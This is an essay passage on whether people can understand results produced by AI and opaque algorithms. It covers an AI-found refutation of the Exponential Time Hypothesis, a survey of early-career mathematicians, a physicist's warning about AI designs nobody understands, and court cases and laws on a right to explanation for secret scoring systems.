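The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows that a gap in understanding can close quickly. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 variables. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

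OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time grows roughly as

2^(K · n · log log n / √log n)

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, the new method eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

OpenAI announced the result on 26 October with a written paper and a Lean proof, and Anthropic later released its own paper. Two days after the announcement, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, giving up the best possible bound to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow had not checked OpenAI's proof, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, and he recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand why. He also mentioned a new consequence of the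 result that Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed.

Less than four weeks after the announcement, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a physics doctorate, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A week later, Cook (2026) reported another, simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Outsiders could also learn things that the original paper did not include. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that even the paper's best version of the method just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so the method will never speed up a real calculation. Szeider also checked that the statement proved in Lean was the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound. A person has to make this check because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but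 not that the theorem is the one people care about.

The 3-SAT method is useless in practice, so its value lies almost entirely in what people learn from it, and experts had a strong reason to study it. They also had a complete argument written for human readers, and some had spent decades on the problem. The hospital's network gives useful answers every day whether or not anyone understands it, so its users feel much less pressure to find out why it works.

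Less famous results may not attract such attention. In early October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. If two experts spent a week on each, the work would take 1,400 person-weeks, which a hundred people could complete in 14 weeks. Finding people willing to do it may be harder than finding the time, because the credit for a theorem goes to whoever proves it first, which is the incentive Thurston complained about.

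### What young mathematicians reported

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, describe a researcher who needed the results of an AI-generated paper for a project but could not understand even its main theorem. None of that paper's human authors could explain it much better, and the project had stalled for several weeks.

That account comes from a survey of graduate students and postdocs that the three MIT mathematicians ran from 17 September to 8 October 2026. They asked colleagues to send an online form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics. The questions covered their careers, how they used AI, whether it had affected their growth as mathematicians, and their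 worries about the field's future. One question was whether they would still want the career if its main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning all the work between checking a proof and the community deeply understanding it.

Of the 266 people who answered a question about their careers, 69.9% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. This figure doesn't measure how far their chances had fallen, so a drop from 90% to 89% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. It also doesn't measure understanding, and many respondents may have been worried about jobs instead, since Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

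People who were upset about AI may also have been more likely to answer. If those whose chance had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 44% would have produced the same 70%. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check". Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI's October release, and all came before the 3-SAT and Riemann results, so opinions may have changed since.

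The written answers reveal more about understanding. One person compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains, which people can cross safely without touching the rock in the valley below. Before AI, this person added, somebody had usually made the journey on foot and could tell the others about it. Another had begun asking AI to explain arguments in papers step by step and found it harder each time to work through one unaided, which would be deskilling. A third said it was hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after AI had given them five, and that they had missed obvious observations as a result. Messeri and Crockett warned of this kind of narrowing.

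Others found that AI helped them understand. One said they could read papers much faster because they didn't have to wait for a supervisor to answer a question. Another compared AI to calculators, saying that calculators had never stopped people who wanted to learn mathematics from taking the time to do so.

One respondent expected AI to reduce the community's understanding even if it could answer any mathematical question, because people would get less funding to study the subject. Clearer proofs alone wouldn't keep people in the field if they were leaving for lack of pay, rather than only making less effort as in the knowledge-collapse model. Some respondents also doubted that anyone would fund proof digestion on a large scale.

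These reports show what some young mathematicians have noticed and what they fear, but not whether mathematicians as a group understand less than before. People can honestly misjudge their own understanding. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Researchers could test understanding better by asking students who had read an AI proof to adapt it to a slightly different problem, and comparing them with students who had first tried to find the proof themselves.

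People's reports also depend on their position in the profession. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) calls AI a "fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage, but worries about what it might destroy. He already has the training that the students fear they will miss. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, the geometer Mark Hagen (2026) therefore asks mathematicians about their place in the profession as well as their views. He doesn't consider the questionnaire rigorous either.

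### Krenn's warning about physics

Mario Krenn, a Tübingen physicist who studies AI as a tool for physics, expects computers to produce solutions physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. In remarks to MIT Technology Review summarised by Newsroom America, he calls this the "dystopia of future science". He considers it unacceptable because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles.

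There may already be an example. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space, and that nobody understands why it works. Physicists can use known laws to calculate how well a proposed detector should perform, much as Lean can check a proof, without understanding the idea behind it. But people may still be able to understand the design in time, since the 3-SAT refutation was also new to almost everyone on 26 October.

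Krenn thinks tools, possibly including AI, could break such solutions into manageable chunks, which resembles Michie's remedy for unreadable decision trees. If each statement in a summary stood for seven more detailed ones, nine levels below the top would be enough to cover the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Someone who read only the top three levels would have 57 statements to learn. In mathematics, a computer could also check that each statement followed from those beneath it, though only people could judge whether the 57 statements conveyed an idea. Such checking would greatly weaken Rudin's objection that an explanation may not match its model.

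Krenn's warning is a forecast, and experts have recently been poor at forecasting AI. In February 2026, Computational Complexity quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as believing that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. Fortnow agreed but warned that this could change quickly. About a month before the Riemann proof, another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, estimated that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050, according to DeepTech. Both medallists expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Krenn could be wrong in either direction, though, because AI might also become better at explaining its solutions.

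Physicists could test the warning on the detector by studying the design and then predicting what would happen if someone removed a mirror or doubled the laser's power. A simulation would show whether they were right, and their answers would be better evidence of understanding than their own opinion of how well they understood the design.

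## Legal cases: the public's claim to reasons

*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts the case of Eric Loomis, who couldn't study the risk scores that a judge cited in sending him to prison. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Loomis in 2013 after someone fired two shots at a house from a car, hurting nobody. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest, which put him at high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

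### A score that neither side could explain

Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), his report listed 21 questions about his record with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct a wrong answer but couldn't find out how much any answer had raised his scores.

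The state's lawyers didn't know how COMPAS worked either. Loomis suspected that it counted being male as a risk in itself, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The justices never found out which was true but still ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

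All seven justices upheld the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). They ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not let the scores settle whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Every report with a score must now carry written warnings, including one that the company has kept the weights secret and another that nobody had yet tested the tool on people in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

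The secrecy of COMPAS may not have lengthened Loomis's prison sentence, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The judge had used them to confirm what Loomis's record already suggested. But the scores depend largely on criminal history, so the judge may have partly counted the same arrests twice. Someone who knew the weights could have worked out how much information the scores added to the record.

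A short list of rules predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does, so the obstacle to giving reasons for a score was secrecy. A judge learns from the court's warnings that the weights are secret, which is useful, but the warnings don't help the judge decide how far to trust a particular score.

### Teachers who could not check the sum

Houston's school district used secret scores more aggressively. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many teachers by comparing their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated each teacher's score and divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. With a standard error of 2, a score of −3.98 gives −1.99, which the district rated "below" average, while a score of −4.02 gives −2.01, which it rated "well below".

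The Houston Independent School District wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and nine teachers and their union sued. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), SAS kept its method for scoring teachers secret even from the district. The district never audited the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would.

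The district also refused to promptly correct mistakes in individual scores. Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' students, so correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's rating.

In May 2017 the court ruled that the teachers' claim of an unfair procedure could go to trial. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. The court did not order SAS to reveal anything. It said that if a public agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the agency should give up the policy and the company can keep its secret.

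The court dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district settled that October, so no court decided whether any particular teacher's score was wrong. The district agreed to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

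Secrecy was the main obstacle here too, but publishing the formula would not have been enough for a teacher to check her score. She would also have needed the test results of thousands of other teachers' students. Even then, she could have confirmed only that SAS had followed its own method. Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher whom the method rated ineffective, would still not have known which of his lessons had supposedly failed. The score gave teachers very little to discuss with colleagues or use to improve their teaching.

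The Wisconsin and Texas courts applied the same constitutional guarantee of due process. They reached different results largely because the Wisconsin judge said the score had made no difference, while Houston had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a teacher's contract.

### Ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but the score showed very good credit and so couldn't account for the refusal.

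A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, the value it gave each fact about her, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. That list suggests the company used a scorecard similar to the nurses' points score, though it never published the scorecard. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't just send a complicated formula, and it can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

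If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

CK was hindered by secrecy and, apparently, by a misleading answer. The ruling also covers complex models, but it may help people less with those. Suppose CK were told that a network would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Like the nurse who reran the network with a shorter stay, she would know the effect of one change in her own case, but not whether the same change would help her neighbour.

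### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws give people reasons for decisions of this kind.

| Law | Who can ask | What the decision-maker must explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Anyone whom a fully automated decision affects significantly | How the system used their data to reach the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone who thinks a decision based on a listed high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
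| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Anyone refused credit | The specific reasons for the refusal |

The GDPR generally also lets people give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A company can't always avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises an earlier case in which the EU court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling interprets the GDPR as it stood in February 2025, and the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 that November.

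The EU AI Act's Article 86 goes further, because it covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. A European judge or school that relied on a score might therefore owe the person affected an explanation. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, the first three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including credit assessment and employment.

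The delay doesn't expressly extend to Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right formally already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying them is in the postponed part. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, though a claimant could answer that the Act already lists the high-risk uses.

The American duty is narrower and wouldn't have helped Loomis or the Houston teachers, because it falls on lenders. A lender must give its reasons when it refuses credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The regulation that implements the Act has long rejected "you did not reach the required score" as a reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a model too complex to explain did not excuse them from giving reasons. The reasons can still be vague, as when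 an applicant learns that she had too many recent credit enquiries but not how many would have been acceptable.

### What people need reasons for

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their interests within institutions that have power over them. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and the reasons for a past decision so that they can contest a mistake.

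An explanation after the fact serves the second purpose better than the first. If CK knew that a recent move lowered her score, she could apply for a phone before moving. A letter explaining the refusal comes too late for that, and the company may have changed its model before she applies again. Planning is therefore easier with rules that people can read beforehand and that stay the same for a while.

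The law professor Frank Pasquale would restrict some decisions to methods that people can explain in ordinary terms. He thinks governments could deny some licences and privileges to banks that can't give customers a narrative account of a loan decision, including the data and algorithms used. They could even require lenders to use public scoring models. Pasquale adds that officials can limit what goes into a system and regulate its results even if nobody can follow the steps between. For example, he would keep health records out of credit scores.

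This is stricter than the EU ruling, which allows a company to keep any model it can explain afterwards. Judging by the FICO contest, lenders might lose little accuracy by complying. But a bank could satisfy Pasquale's rule with a plausible explanation that doesn't match its model, so someone would have to check the explanation against the model.

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, think that explanation is too modest a goal for systems used by professionals. They want these systems to be contestable, meaning that users can question and challenge a prediction while using the system. Their main example is software that helps lawyers find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They argue that lawyers should be able to engage with it as they work, because legal remedies come late, are expensive and settle one case at a time.

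The workplace evidence supports contestability more than disclosure alone, because the radiologists who made use of their AI tools were the ones who questioned the results. But a nurse who disputes a patient's score needs time to object and a colleague who will act on what she finds, so a button for recording disagreement would achieve little if nobody read the objections.

### Poor governance, gaming and expert judgement

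Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that calling systems inscrutable makes it too easy for their owners to avoid responsibility. Somebody chose each system's purpose and decided that the system worked well enough to use. Outsiders can demand the evidence for that decision without following every calculation. If no evidence exists, Kroll would call the problem malpractice. He also rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy, because it does nothing about unfairness between groups and may not even help the individual understand.

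The Houston and Wisconsin cases both support Kroll's argument, and complicated mathematics had little to do with either failure. The Houston district relied on scores it had never audited, and Wisconsin used COMPAS for sentencing before anyone had validated it on the state's own population.

His argument is less convincing when a well-tested model is also complex. A reviewer who saw only the pneumonia model's purpose and test results would probably have missed its mistake about asthma. Kroll wants reviewers to look for causes, and says they should reject a credit model that relies on applicants' clothes. That is easy if clothing is a listed input, but if the model is a network that takes photographs as input, reviewers first have to discover that it relies on the clothes.

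Kroll's example also shows how disclosure can invite gaming. If people know that a lender rewards smart clothes, they can borrow a suit. Secrecy makes this harder, but so does a better choice of inputs. If a score is based on paying bills on time, people have to pay on time to raise it. Loomis couldn't have changed his 12 earlier arrests, so the risk of gaming gave Northpointe little reason to hide how COMPAS weighted them. That risk is a stronger reason for secrecy when people can change an input, such as a credit card balance, for a week without changing their real risk.

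In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often act on reasons that only people with similar training can appreciate. If they must justify every decision to outsiders, they may invent reasons the public will accept, or make only the decisions they can defend publicly. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient won't cope at home but have nothing on his chart to point to. If every home visit needs a reason the public can check, she could cite one she doesn't believe or leave him without a visit. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, so the aim is to balance that benefit against the harm to expert judgment.

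Something like this may have happened in Houston. Supervisors also rated teachers' classroom practice, and the teachers alleged that the district pressed supervisors to align those ratings with the test scores. The district denied this, and the court found a genuine dispute on the point. If the teachers were right, a measurable public goal overrode professional judgement even though the formula was secret.

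Nguyen's argument is about people with trained judgement. It doesn't extend easily to a scorecard, which has no unspoken skill that publicity could damage. A neural network is more like a trained person, because a version simple enough to state publicly might predict less accurately. Researchers can measure that loss of accuracy by comparing models, but harm to a nurse's judgement is harder to detect. A hospital could ask nurses to justify unusual decisions to other nurses, who can recognise a good reason that would mean little to an outsider.

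The remaining objection is trade secrecy, which the three courts handled differently. The Wisconsin court protected the secret but required a warning, the Texas court was prepared to stop the policy, and the EU court required the secret to be submitted to a judge or regulator. Chesterman points out that courts can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure and ordinary complexity by calling experts, but neither remedy works for deep learning methods that nobody can explain. Zittrain's proposal to place widely used models in escrow has the same limit.

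A company can reasonably protect its investment, but a public agency doesn't have to buy the product. After the Houston settlement, the American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district then had to do without these scores. Whether that was a loss or a benefit depends on whether the scores identified poor teaching.

### Why one person's reason may teach nobody else

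Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and sends each of them an honest letter giving the main reason. Each person learns something about their own application, but not how often the lender gives that reason, how much weight it carries, or whether it excludes one group more than another. Kluttz and colleagues observe that laws of this kind serve individual rather than collective understanding.

The applicants could pool what they know. If the lender used a scorecard with 20 unknown point values and told people their totals, 20 applicants with suitably different records could work out every value. But letters usually give reasons instead of totals, and people who have been refused a loan rarely know one another. If the lender used a network with 1.4 million weights, applicants might not be able to work out a rule that anyone could state, even from thousands of letters.

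People can also learn about a system by comparing many of its results, even without explanations for individual ones. ProPublica examined about 10,000 defendants in Florida and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis, but others could examine and debate it. A single defendant could not have discovered this pattern from the reasons for his own score.

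Knowledge gained under the EU ruling mostly stays private. If Dun & Bradstreet claims a trade secret, a judge may read the formula and CK may receive part of it, but the next customer a phone company turns down will have to start again. Houston's teachers won a change that covered all their colleagues, but it got rid of the scores, and the settlement did not require SAS to tell anyone how it had calculated them.
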